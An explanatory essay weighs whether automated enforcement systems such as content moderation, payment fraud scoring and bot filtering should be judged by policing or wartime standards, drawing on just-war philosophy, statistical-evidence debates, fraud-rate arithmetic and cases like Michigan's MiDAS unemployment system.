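# Should AI systems that enforce rules follow a policing model or a war model?

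## The systems in question and the two models

Online platforms, payment companies and network operators enforce their rules with software that detects suspected rule-breaking and acts against the person or account behind it, often before anyone has looked at the case. This software is called an enforcement system here. Two older sets of standards might govern its actions. The policing model uses the standards for law enforcement, under which officers need grounds to suspect the particular person, must use the mildest means that will work, must strictly protect bystanders and must answer afterwards for what they did. The war model uses the standards for fighting an enemy, under which soldiers may choose targets by membership or role, strike without warning and harm bystanders so long as the harm is not excessive.

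Three invented cases give an idea of the acts in question.

A woman posts a photograph of her bruised arm to a support group for victims of domestic violence. The platform's software classifies the picture as graphic violence and removes it within seconds.

A man on holiday abroad tries to pay a garage by card for repairs to his van. He has never used the card in that country and the sum is large, so the payment company's software freezes the payment. The van stays in the garage over the weekend.

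A hall of residence connects its 400 students to the internet through one shared IP address. A virus on one student's laptop starts trying stolen passwords on a shop's website, and the shop's filter blocks the address. This stops the attack but also prevents the other 399 students from reaching the website.

The platform and the payment company misjudged the person. The shop was right about the laptop but also shut out hundreds of people who had no part in the attack.

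### From signals to a score to an act

All three systems work in roughly the same way. The software collects signals about an event, a statistical model combines them into a score, and the operator chooses an action for each range of scores. For example, the payment company Worldline checks the buyer's location, whether the connection runs through a proxy (a relay that can hide its origin), the internet address it comes from and the bank that issued the card. Worldline then produces a score between 0.01 and 100, which it tells merchants to read as the percentage probability of fraud.

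The threshold is the score above which the system acts. *Transaction risk prevention* describes how the payment processor Stripe uses hundreds of risk factors to score a payment from 0 to 99. By default, a score of 65 means elevated risk and 75 means high risk. Stripe blocks high-risk payments unless the business decides otherwise. It allows elevated-risk payments, though on some plans a person can review them. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, scores requests by how likely they are to come from a bot, but on its scale a lower score means greater suspicion. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, a request that scores 1 is almost certainly automated and one that scores 99 is almost certainly human. Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* suggests blocking requests that score 1 and responding to scores from 2 to 29 with a challenge, a test meant to tell people from programs.

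A false positive occurs when the system acts against someone who broke no rule, as happened to the woman with the bruise. A false negative occurs when the system lets a rule-breaker through. An operator who lowers a fraud threshold catches more fraud but also stops more honest customers. Unless the score perfectly separates fraudsters from honest customers, no threshold avoids both errors.

The best threshold therefore depends on costs, and it can be lower than one might expect. Suppose a merchant loses an amount L on each fraudulent sale it accepts, and forgoes a profit C on each honest sale it refuses. If p is the probability of fraud, refusing is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / (C + L). With L at $100 and C at $20, the threshold is 20/120, or about 17%. At that point the merchant is refusing payments that are five times as likely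 to be honest as fraudulent, and is right to do so by its own accounts, which leave out the customer's lost weekend.

Real systems leave much of this choice to the business. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes the settings now replacing the older block at a fixed score. A business can choose to maximise protection, maximise revenue or balance the two. Another control blocks additional payments of elevated or high risk during a wave of fraud against the business, and relaxes when the wave has passed. A customer whose payment scores 70 might therefore be accepted on Monday and refused on Tuesday because other people attempted fraud in between. Stripe states that an elevated score does not mean the payment is fraudulent.

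The error rate of such systems can be measured as a share of all content or as a share of removals. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced that quarter. According to the passage that Social Media Today quoted, it removed less than 0.1% of all items incorrectly, and more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. So up to one removal in ten on Facebook, and about one in eight on Instagram, may have hit a post that broke no rule. The share of removals is the better measure for judging an act of enforcement, because it gives the chance that the person affected was innocent. However, the figures also include wrongful removals by human reviewers, according to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025).

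Software errors also tend to occur in clusters. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug in the last quarter of 2025 more than doubled the number of false positives for what the company called a very brief period. Some errors are hard to detect, because once a payment is blocked, no one can observe whether it was fraudulent. Stripe alters the reported score on a small subset of payments partly to measure its false positive rate.

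The European Union's Digital Services Act obliges online platforms to file a statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content or account. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* recorded 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, covering product listings as well as posts. Platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated, but this figure is somewhat uncertain. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined 630 million statements from the eight largest social media platforms and found problems of consistency and completeness at every one. They also recount earlier research in which X, Facebook and Instagram disclosed heavy use of fully automated moderation in their own reports but did not label the corresponding database entries that way, so the true share could well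 be higher. Meta plans to move in phases to what it calls AI-first enforcement, with people still making the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts (*Transforming content enforcement with AI*, 2026).

### Four conditions for defensive harm

In the automated share of these decisions nobody weighs the single case, so any moral standard has to work through the threshold and the choice of act. Philosophers have worked out what such a standard might contain mostly by thinking about self-defence. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, sets out four conditions on which they generally agree, all of which a justified act of defence must meet:

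1. The defender faces an unjustified threat.
2. There is some ground for preferring the defender's interests to those of the target.
3. The harm is proportionate: the threat is serious enough to justify that much force.
4. The harm is necessary to avert the threat.

Philosophers interpret each of these conditions differently, however. Many justify preferring the defender by appealing to liability, meaning that the attacker has lost, through his own conduct, the right not to be harmed in this way. He can be liable without deserving punishment. Others think a defender may give his own interests extra weight, even against someone who is not liable. That view seems hard to extend to a platform or a payment company, which is usually protecting somebody else.

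Lazar is writing about soldiers and people defending their lives. He does not apply his conditions to cases like the invented ones, but doing so reveals a different fault in each. The removal fails at the start because the bruised arm threatened nobody. The man with the van looked like a threat on the evidence the software had, but he had done nothing to lose his claim to be left alone, and it is an open question whether looking suspicious is ever enough to lose it. The attack from the hall of residence was real, but the block may have been disproportionate, because it affected 399 others, and unnecessary, because the shop might have been able to put a challenge in front of the address instead. Even the owner of the laptop may not have known about the virus.

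### The two models side by side

The policing and war models are two ways of filling in these conditions for states. In January 2012 the International Committee of the Red Cross brought 22 experts from 16 countries to Geneva to discuss which set of rules applies when, given that armies in modern conflicts often do police work as well as fighting. The resulting report, Gaggioli (2013), in *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts*, records the debate without setting out the organisation's own legal position. It uses the names "law enforcement paradigm" and "conduct of hostilities paradigm" for what are here the policing model and the war model. The main differences are these:

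| | Policing model | War model |
|---|---|---|
| When may an agent use force? | As a last resort, for an aim such as self-defence or a lawful arrest; lethal force only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury | At any time against a legitimate target who has not surrendered or become unable to fight; the need is presumed |
| Against whom? | A person who poses a concrete danger | Members of the enemy's forces, whatever they are doing, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting |
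| Does harm to the target count? | Yes, and the agent must use the smallest amount of force that will do | No; proportionality protects only the civilians nearby |
| How much bystander harm? | As little as possible | Any amount that is not excessive in relation to the expected military advantage |
| When must the state investigate? | After every killing, or at least after every alleged violation of the right to life | Chiefly on an allegation of a war crime, and after certain deaths of prisoners |

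"Proportionality" means different things in the two models. A police officer must weigh the suspect's life against the danger the suspect poses. A soldier attacking an enemy fighter weighs only the lives of bystanders. Even under the policing model, Gaggioli notes, the European Court of Human Rights does not automatically find a violation when a bystander dies, provided the force was absolutely necessary and strictly proportionate.

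Most of the experts thought it unrealistic to investigate every killing in an armed conflict, and odd to investigate lawful ones. Some pointed out that one often cannot tell whether an attack was proportionate without investigating it. The Geneva meeting did not discuss software, but the difficulty is at least as great there. Meta calculates its share of correct removals by sampling the content it has acted on and estimating how much of it broke the rules. A company that never reviewed its blocks would have no basis for calling them proportionate.

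Some experts proposed a simple test in which police follow police rules and soldiers follow the rules of war. Most experts rejected it because soldiers sometimes make arrests and police officers sometimes end up in combat. If they are right, the fact that a payment company is neither an army nor a police force does little to settle which model it should follow. But it still matters that the company is not a state, because human rights law itself binds only states. A company that adopted the policing model would do so for moral reasons or because some other law required it.

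The models can lead to opposite orders in the same situation, as the first case put to the experts shows. A government is fighting an organised armed group on its own territory. The army learns that one of the group's fighters is asleep at home with his family, in an area the government controls. Under the war model, the army may kill him if the expected harm to his family is not excessive and it takes the required precautions. Under the policing model, it must try to arrest him and may shoot to kill only if he puts someone's life in imminent danger.

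A small majority of the experts favoured the war model here. Their main argument was that the law of armed conflict is the more specific law for such a situation. Several added that the man's status or function as a fighter decides the matter, because if soldiers had to wait until he posed an imminent threat, fighters would in effect have the protection of civilians. The minority answered that everything else about the case pointed towards policing, since he was asleep and isolated in an area the government controlled, so an arrest was feasible. They also doubted that status could be decisive in a civil war, where fighters seldom wear uniforms and the law does not define who counts as one.

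The two sides disagreed less in practice than in theory, because most of those on the war side expected a reasonable commander to order a capture anyway, for intelligence and public support. There is a separate dispute over whether the law ever requires a capture. The Red Cross holds that soldiers should not kill a fighter whom they can clearly capture at no extra risk. Boddens Hosang (2017), in *The Effects of Paradigm Shifts on the Rules*, replies that this view does not reflect what states do or what they accept as law.

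Every expert agreed that the army could not kill the man in the bed on sight if he were a civilian who had taken part in the fighting at some time in the past. The bed, the family and the danger he poses that night might all be the same, but his membership would be different. That difference matters in status-based targeting, which means acting against someone for belonging to a group or category, whatever that person is doing.

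Platforms face a similar choice with dormant accounts, though the experts did not draw this parallel. Suppose investigators trace a ring of scammers and find an account in it that has not yet sent a message. A platform following the war model could delete the account at once, while one following the policing model would start with a milder measure, such as asking the holder to prove their identity, and delete the account only if the holder went on to do something with it. Meta took down 10.9 million accounts associated with scam centres in 2025, and an account can be associated with a scam centre before it has approached anyone.

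### Can rules about killing govern account bans?

One objection to applying these models to AI systems is that both exist to regulate killing, and account bans don't kill anyone. The Geneva report partly supports this objection. The experts considered only lethal or potentially lethal force against people, and Gaggioli remarks that the relation between the two models is very different when the target is an object, because the right to life is no longer at stake, but rights such as property and privacy are. Deleting a post or freezing a payment is surely closer to using force against an object.

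The political theorist James Pattison responds to a version of the objection in *From Defence to Offence* (2020), a paper on private firms that carry out cyber operations. He accepts that the framework philosophers developed for war may not apply to operations that do much less damage. But he thinks the principles of liability, necessity and proportionality apply to lesser harms as well as to killing.

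This seems right, as Lazar's own example of necessity helps to show. A defender who can save himself either by killing his attacker or by breaking her leg must break her leg. By the same reasoning, he would have to push her over instead if that were enough, and it is hard to see why the reasoning would stop applying at some still smaller harm. Policing mostly involves lesser harms anyway, since officers warn, detain and search far more often than they shoot.

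The objection does rule out copying the table across line by line. When the target has less at stake, a less serious threat can justify the act, and perhaps weaker evidence can too. Mistakes are also easier to undo. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in two years, whereas no investigation can reverse the killing of the sleeping fighter. Because mistakes are easier to undo, there is less reason to treat force as a last resort, and people have more to gain from a review afterwards. The harm can still be serious. A frozen payment may be somebody's rent, and restoring it a month later does not undo an eviction.

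Another doubt is whether moderation is defence or punishment. Many people who lose a post or an account feel that the platform has punished them, and if it has, we should ask whether they were guilty and whether the penalty was fair. Howard (2024), in *The Ethics of Social Media*, argues that a platform that deletes a dangerous post is instead trying to defuse a continuing threat and protect the people it endangers. Deterring others is a welcome side effect but doesn't justify the deletion. Howard starts from the ordinary duty to rescue. Someone who can pull a drowning person from a pond, or stop a bully from attacking a child, without unreasonable sacrifice, has to do it, and platforms are well placed and equipped to help when speech puts people in danger. He applies the ethics of defence to moderation directly, which neither Lazar nor the Geneva experts do.

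If Howard is right, a platform does not have to show that a user deserves to suffer before it takes a post down. Someone who passes on a dangerous medical rumour in good faith may deserve no penalty, but the post is still dangerous. The platform still has to satisfy the four conditions and stop acting against the post once the threat ends.

His argument covers less than platforms do, though. He says the duty to rescue supports removing wrongful speech that a platform learns about, but he bases the more demanding duty to search for it on a separate argument about complicity. He is also writing about posts, whereas a ban stops everything the user might have gone on to write, perhaps most of it harmless. A ban therefore requires a prediction about the person as well as a judgement about a post. A ban that a platform imposes automatically after a set number of violations looks much more like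 a penalty. The ground that platforms report most often in the European database is a catch-all, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Some of those violations may endanger people. Where they do not, there is no threat to avert, and the platform needs a different justification, perhaps its right to decide what sort of service it runs.

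## Liability: who may be blocked, and on what evidence

A platform or payment company that wants to stop a threat still has to explain why a particular person should bear the burden. It might cite the person's conduct, such as typing in a stolen card number. It might cite membership of a category, as when a platform deletes a silent account because a ring of scammers opened it. Or it might cite responsibility for a threat, which a person can have while doing nothing. For example, the author of the virus on the student's laptop may have been asleep when it attacked the shop.

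Conduct, membership and responsibility are competing tests of whether a person is liable. Whichever test is chosen, most of the difficulty with fraud scores is in establishing from the evidence whether a given customer meets it.

### Why soldiers may attack one another

The best-known defence of the war model's answer is *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) by the political theorist Michael Walzer. He holds that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other, whichever side is in the right. In the tradition he draws on, "innocent" means something like "harmless", so people are immune from attack as long as they threaten nobody. Soldiers give up that immunity by fighting. On this view, invaders do not wrong a conscript by shooting at him, even if he is blamelessly defending his village.

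Walzer does not think the same holds for crime. A bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for a gun cannot plead self-defence, because he had no right to rob the bank. Walzer thinks war is different because states coerce, persuade and deceive their soldiers, leaving them hardly any personal choice.

The philosopher McMahan (2004) rejects this account in *The Ethics of Killing in War*. His first objection is that an army sitting in its barracks with no plans for war threatens nobody, so by Walzer's own test its soldiers are still immune, and an invader who bombs them in a surprise attack wrongs them. The soldiers would fight if someone attacked them, but so would plenty of civilians, so this can't be what makes the soldiers liable. Posing a threat isn't enough to make someone liable either. If a villain attacks you and you fight back, you become a threat to him, but hardly anyone thinks he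 may now kill you in self-defence. Coercion and deception may excuse a soldier from blame, but they do not make it permissible for him to fight.

McMahan does not discuss software, but the soldiers in the barracks resemble the dormant scam account. The account has not threatened anyone either, so a platform that relied on Walzer's test would have to wait for the first message. McMahan's own view gives the platform a better argument. He thinks a sleeping soldier on the unjust side is a legitimate target because the soldier is taking part in a continuing attack with many phases, and opening accounts for later use could be one phase of a fraud. Membership then matters only as evidence that the account's holder is taking part. If the platform knows only that the holder once logged in from a phone that a scammer also used, it has very little such evidence.

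### Responsibility without blame

McMahan's own test for liability is moral responsibility for an unjust threat, which he defends with a science-fiction case. A villain kidnaps a woman in her sleep and implants a device in her brain that forces her to hunt you down and kill you. She may watch in horror, but she cannot stop herself. McMahan concludes that she has done nothing to lose her right not to be killed, and that you may do no more to her than to an innocent bystander. He concedes that this goes against common sense.

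Now suppose the villain is helpless on a respirator and can't call her off. You can escape only by taking the battery that keeps him alive. He no longer threatens you, but if you must kill one of them, McMahan thinks it should be him, because he is responsible for somebody having to die.

Responsibility in this sense does not require blame. A careful driver whose car endangers someone through no fault of hers has some responsibility for the danger, because she chose to do something that carries a known risk. Excuses such as ignorance or duress reduce both a person's responsibility and the amount of harm a defender may inflict on them. McMahan argues that in the first American war against Iraq, the coalition was permitted to do whatever was necessary to stop the well-paid volunteers of the Republican Guard, but may have had to accept extra risks to spare conscripts whom the regime had forced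 into the desert by threatening their families.

The hall of residence contains the same range of people. The person who wrote the virus resembles the villain. The laptop's owner is more like the driver, since connecting a computer to the internet carries a small known risk, and the other 399 students have no responsibility. Ideally the virus writer would bear the harm, but the shop cannot reach him. *Moral Reasoning and Action in War* (Underwood, 2019), a thesis by a serving American army officer, stresses that liability is comparative. Slight responsibility can make someone liable to a very great harm if every other way of distributing the harm would be worse. On that view the shop may cut off the laptop's owner, even if she is blameless, if the only alternatives are to let the attack continue or to cut off the whole building.

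A test this broad can make too many people liable. Voters and taxpayers bear a little responsibility for an unjust war, so the test might seem to make most of a country's citizens legitimate targets. McMahan answers that the traditional rule faces a more damaging form of the same objection. Payment companies would have a similar problem, because customers who reuse passwords and shops that store card numbers carelessly all contribute to fraud. A bank that refused everyone with some share of responsibility would turn away most of its customers. Underwood's comparison helps somewhat, since a thief using a stolen card is far more responsible than the customer who lost it.

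### Suspicion of a particular person

Police officers are supposed to have grounds for suspecting the person they act against. Jorgensen's *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* quotes Justice Stevens of the US Supreme Court, who called this requirement a shield against "arbitrary action, caprice, and harassment". Stevens was dissenting in *Samson v. California* (2006), where the majority allowed police to search people on parole without suspecting them of anything. So even under a policing model, officers can sometimes act on a person's status instead of suspicion.

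The requirement also limits what counts as evidence. Jorgensen recounts the case of Charles Shonubi, whom a US court convicted of smuggling heroin on eight trips. The court took the amount he was carrying when officers caught him and multiplied it by eight to estimate the total. An appeal court sent the case back, and prosecutors then offered statistics on what other smugglers at the same airport had carried. The appeal court rejected those as well, because they concerned drug trafficking in general and not Shonubi. Jorgensen also quotes the philosopher Duff, whose reason for such strictness is that the state must presume each citizen harmless until that citizen's own criminal conduct shows otherwise.

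A fraud score meets only half of this standard. The ground for blocking a payment is conduct. The company stopped the man with the broken van because it suspected that his payment was fraudulent, not because he was a traveller. But its evidence came largely from other people. As Jorgensen explains, a risk score is based on how often an outcome occurred among people in a database who shared certain features with the person in question. The company suspected the man because of what had happened with other large payments made far from the cardholder's home.

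Some scores rest on circumstances that nobody would choose, whereas a cardholder at least decides to make a foreign payment. Dancy (2026) notes in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* that tools that predict reoffending can raise an offender's score because of parental neglect, financial stress or the crimes of relatives.

### Can statistics about others justify acting against one person?

Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about whether statistical evidence is enough to hold someone liable, mostly with courts in mind. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) begins with a bus that causes an accident. In one version, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies it as a Blue Bus Company bus. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. The chance of error is the same, yet courts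 accept the witness's testimony and typically won't hold the company liable based on its market share. Most philosophers who write about such cases also distrust the market-share evidence. Ross says that defending liability in these cases is heretical in recent philosophy, though some writers make an exception for evidence with a minuscule chance of error, such as DNA.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, traces the difference to causes. If a witness says that a taxi looked red, its being red would explain why he says so. A company's share of the taxis in town has no such causal connection with the accident. But statistics can sometimes have one. If the racial make-up of a firm's workforce differs widely from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both that difference and the firm's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

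Thomson thinks this causal link is valuable because it keeps a correct verdict from being a matter of luck, even if it doesn't make the verdict more likely to be correct. Suppose a man tells his friend "I know you are going to lose that lottery" merely because the odds are long. He shouldn't say this, even if the friend does lose, because his words imply that he has inside information that would guarantee the result. The more a mistake would harm the listener, the surer the speaker has to be of this guarantee. Jurors who declare a defendant guilty impose liability on him, so they have to be much surer than someone who tells a friend that there is cold chicken in the fridge.

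Under Thomson's test, which she devised for courts, a fraud score mixes evidence about the individual with statistics about a group. A thief may use a proxy to hide the fraud he is committing, so the proxy can be evidence about him. The fraud rate among cards from a particular bank is more like the share of taxis. A merchant who sees only the final score cannot tell which kind of evidence produced it.

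Enoch and colleagues propose a different test, sensitivity. A court's belief is sensitive if the court would probably not hold it if it were false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the market share would have been the same. The freeze on the garage payment fails this test. The software flagged the payment even though it was honest, because neither the foreign country nor the size of the bill depended on the man's honesty.

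But they do not think courts should insist on sensitivity for its own sake. They ask which of two legal systems you would choose for your children: one that convicts only when it knows the accused is guilty, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge. They object to statistics because of incentives instead. Suppose 98% of the people at a stadium got in without paying, and courts would convict anyone there on that figure. John, who is deciding whether to buy a ticket, has no legal incentive to buy one, because a court would convict him either way.

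Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, argues that the case against statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, because all evidence rests on generalisations. Witness testimony, for example, is useful only because people can usually recognise what they have seen. A judge who refuses bail after considering a man's drug use and lack of steady work is also generalising, often using generalisations that have been tested less than an algorithm has. Chiao thinks it is better to judge a method by how often it gets the answer right over many cases.

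A demand for individual evidence can also protect injustice. Georgia had sentenced a man named McCleskey to death. He presented an analysis showing that people who killed white victims were far more likely to receive a death sentence than people who killed black victims. In 1987 the US Supreme Court rejected his claim by five votes to four, because he had not shown that any individual official had discriminated against him. A customer who suspects that a fraud system treats people from his country worse might be in the same position, since he would probably have only statistics as evidence.

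Chiao replies that people also obey the law for moral and social reasons, so the damage to incentives will vary and may often be small. That seems right for payments, since a traveller whose card is declined at every foreign garage is far more likely to start carrying cash than to start stealing cards.

If the aim is to stop as few honest payments as possible for each fraud prevented, Chiao's concern with accuracy over many cases seems the right place to start. But it does not address how the errors are distributed. A method can be accurate overall and still repeatedly stop honest payments from the same people, such as migrants who send money home. Jorgensen thinks the right to be treated as an individual is a right to a fair share of the law's burdens and benefits. Wrongdoing by some people does not justify imposing extra burdens on others who resemble them. She would allow criminal law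 to use a predictor only if people can deliberately control it, they can know that officials use it, and those who bear its unavoidable burdens get a greater benefit in return.

Her conditions are specific to criminal law, but fraud blocking meets the last of them fairly well, because the block also protects the cardholder, who is a potential victim. It does worse on control, at least for people who have to travel for work, and openness is harder still. Jorgensen accepts that secrecy might have a point where offenders can easily change a weak signal and carry on offending. Card thieves often can, for example by looking for a relay in the cardholder's home town once they learn that foreign connections raise the score. Payment companies therefore have a better excuse for secrecy than many of the courts and police forces she has in mind.

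### Ten million payments

The standard examples in this dispute involve evidence that is right at least six times in ten. A fraud flag can be right far less often, even when the software is good, because fraud is rare. Suppose a company handles 10 million payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. Its software catches 90% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
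|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 108,900 | 9,891,100 | 10,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 108,900 flags, or about 8%, are right. The software flags about eleven honest payments for every fraud it catches. The flags are still useful, because a flagged payment is more than 80 times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random.

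The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common fraud is. Chiao illustrates this with a test that detects 90% of the people who have some trait and clears 80% of those who do not. A positive result is right one time in three if 10% of the population has the trait, and about two times in three if 30% has it. In the payment example, if a wave of attacks raised the fraud rate from 0.1% to 1%, the share of flags that are correct would rise from 8% to about 48%.

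For half the flags to be right at the original fraud rate, the software would have to cut its false positives from 1% of honest payments to about 0.09%. A company that loses a lot to each fraud might have little financial reason to make that improvement. At the earlier costs of $100 per accepted fraud and $20 per refused honest sale, blocking every flagged payment saves the merchant $900,000 and costs it about $2 million, so the merchant should raise the threshold. But if each fraud costs $400, because the shop sells laptops, the same blocks save $3.6 million and still cost about $2 million, so the shop gains even though it turns away eleven honest customers for each fraud it stops.

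Under the policing model, a flag with an 8% chance of being right justifies a closer look, but it would be far too little evidence for an arrest and seems too little for closing an account. If the company ran a second check that was just as accurate and made its errors independently, both checks would flag the same 8,100 frauds and 999 honest payments, so about 89% of those shared flags would be right. The gain would usually be smaller in practice because real checks often make the same mistakes. A man on holiday, for example, looks unusual by several measures at once. Whether the company may freeze the payment while it investigates depends on what milder steps it has.

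The war model permits soldiers to strike without warning only at enemies. A soldier who thinks there is an 8% chance that a man is a fighter has not identified an enemy, and the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Collateral damage refers to people who suffer because they are near a target, whereas the software picked out each of the 99,900 honest payments and stopped it on purpose. The honest customers are therefore mistaken targets, and under the war model soldiers may not attack civilians just because enough of the other people they attack are fighters.

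An operator could stop claiming that the people it blocks are liable and argue instead that the harm is small enough to impose on innocent people. McMahan leaves room for this argument, since he says people may inflict some lesser harms even on a bystander to save their own lives. Preventing card fraud is a much weaker reason than saving a life, so the harm would have to be much smaller. A one-minute delay while the bank sends a text message is probably small enough. A weekend without a van is harder to defend, and if the man needs the van to earn his living, an 8% chance of fraud looks like a poor reason to take it away.

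### Mistaken identity

In July 2005, a day after a failed bomb attack in London, police in an Underground station shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. In *Shooting to Kill*, Miller (2016) concentrates on three errors. Officers were watching for a suspect named Hussain Osman at the place de Menezes came out of, but they never established whether he was Osman or made their uncertainty clear to their commander. The commander did not have him stopped before he reached the station, when he could have endangered only a few people. The two officers who shot him had no good evidence that he was carrying a bomb.

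Miller thinks that by the end the two officers faced a real dilemma, because holding fire might have cost many lives. He considers them morally responsible for de Menezes's death but not to blame for it. On McMahan's view, de Menezes was never liable, since he was responsible for no threat. McMahan accepts that people in such situations have to act on well-grounded presumptions, but a presumption about a man does not change what he has done. If this is right, looking suspicious is never enough to make someone liable, though it can excuse the people who act against him. The same holds for the man with the van, who has a complaint even if the software was well designed.

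Miller adds that even if the man had been Osman, the police would not have known whether he was carrying a bomb that day. A policy of killing known bombers on sight, without knowing whether an attack was imminent, would resemble how armies treat enemy fighters. He argues that imminence is crucial in policing but not necessarily in war. Although Miller does not make the comparison, a blocklist of known fraudsters follows the military model. It stops every payment a listed person tries to make, including legitimate ones such as paying for groceries.

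In London, the surveillance officers' uncertainty did not reach the officers who fired. A fraud score can preserve uncertainty because it is a number on a scale, but applying a fixed threshold discards that information. A merchant who learns only that the software blocked a payment cannot tell whether the payment barely crossed the threshold or was almost certainly fraudulent.

In drone attacks often called signature strikes, the United States has killed people in Pakistan and Yemen without knowing their names, because their behaviour resembled that of militants. The ground for such a strike is membership of an armed group, and the pattern of behaviour is the evidence of membership. A fraud score uses a pattern as evidence of conduct instead, so it does not need the idea of an enemy group. Both methods can wrongly flag many people when militants or fraudsters are rare. In a region where few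 men are militants, a pattern that fits nearly every militant may still fit far more farmers and traders. If nobody identifies the dead afterwards, the error rate stays unknown.

### Michigan's unemployment system

An agency that treats flags as findings can wrongly accuse thousands of people, as Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency did with MiDAS, a system for detecting fraud by people claiming benefits. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reported that MiDAS produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015, and that an initial state review found an error rate of 93%. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

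The results of appeals were consistent with this. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. People with a good defence may be more likely to appeal, so that figure alone could exaggerate the problem. But the auditor also found that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, which kept some of the accused from appealing in time.

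The system's flags were about as unreliable as those in the example of the ten million payments, but the rarity of fraud was probably not the only cause. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that the Detroit Free Press obtained from the state. They point to a major fault in importing data into the $47 million system, so it often accused people without all the information it needed. For nearly two years it ran without active human oversight, so claimants could not count on anyone reading evidence of innocence in their files.

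Michigan also went well beyond refusing payments to people it flagged. It accused people of fraud, stripped them of benefits and demanded money they did not owe. The lawsuit that followed concerned wages and tax refunds that the state had seized without due process, according to the attorney general's announcement of the settlement (State of Michigan, 2022). The agency was largely judging past claims, so it did not face the urgency that the officers in the Underground station did, and it had time to gather evidence about each person before taking anything. Thomson's point about the harm that mistakes do applies especially here, since an official finding of fraud can deprive a family of its income.

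In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs were entitled to monetary compensation. The state then agreed to pay $20 million (Michigan Public, 2022), but only to people whose money it had first taken on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded many of those it had wrongly accused. A news report in the AI Incident Database puts the number of eligible people at about 8,100, roughly a fifth of those the system had accused.

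## Necessity: when a milder measure must be used

Even if its flags had been reliable, Michigan's agency would have had to decide what to do to the people it flagged. It could have written to them or asked their employers for wage records before it seized anyone's tax refund. Necessity allows a harmful measure only when no less harmful one would work well enough. Milder measures often work slightly less well, and police and soldiers differ in how they decide what is well enough.

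### Last resort, and the planning behind it

Under the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990), a set of United Nations standards for police, officers should try non-violent means before using force. An officer who is about to shoot must normally give a clear warning and leave enough time for the person to heed it, unless the delay would put somebody in danger. Governments should also equip officers with a range of weapons, including non-lethal ones, since an officer who carries only a gun cannot use a milder weapon even when one would work.

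The best-known ruling on this kind of preparation is the European Court of Human Rights' *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995). In March 1988, soldiers of the SAS, a British special forces regiment, shot dead three members of the IRA in Gibraltar. The soldiers believed the three had parked a car bomb and could set it off by pressing a button, but the car contained no bomb and none of the three was armed.

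The European Convention on Human Rights permits potentially lethal force only where it is "absolutely necessary" for a purpose such as defending people from violence. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly thought they had to shoot, and that their own actions did not violate this rule. It still found a violation, by ten votes to nine, because of how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation. The majority questioned the authorities' decision not to stop the suspects at the border. An observer's suspicion about the car had reached the soldiers as a definite report of a bomb. According to Tan (1995), in *Killing of IRA suspects breached right to life*, the authorities' failure to allow for errors in their intelligence, together with the soldiers' training to use lethal force, counted against them.

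The nine dissenting judges warned against hindsight. They wrote that the authorities might not have had enough evidence to hold the suspects at the border, and that releasing them would have shown the IRA how ready the authorities were. They also thought chance had played a part, because a police siren happened to sound as the soldiers closed in and may have prompted the suspects' movements that led the soldiers to fire. Without the siren, they thought, the soldiers might well have arrested all three without firing. The dissenters also assessed the planning, but they found it reasonable.

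The operator of an enforcement system is in much the same position as the people who planned the Gibraltar operation, because the software can take only the actions that the operator has built. If a payment company has built no option between accepting a payment and blocking it, a block may well be the mildest effective measure available at the time. The company would still be at fault for not building a way to text the customer.

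The Court's exact wording is harder to apply to AI systems. It described "absolutely necessary" as a stricter test than "necessary in a democratic society", which governs limits on privacy, free expression and some other rights. Deleting a post is much more like limiting expression than like shooting someone, so the looser test is the better comparison.

### Must soldiers capture when they safely can?

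Military necessity is a far more permissive idea. In 1948, an American tribunal trying German generals at Nuremberg in the Hostages case ruled that a warring party may use "any amount and kind of force" to make the enemy submit with the least loss of time, lives and money, subject to the laws of war. Lazar writes in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* that soldiers use the term to mean roughly military advantage. He thinks the law's real counterpart to a defender's duty of restraint is Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires precautions in attack. But those precautions are for civilians, so if two plans would defeat a platoon equally well, the article gives a commander no reason to choose the one that leaves more of the platoon alive.

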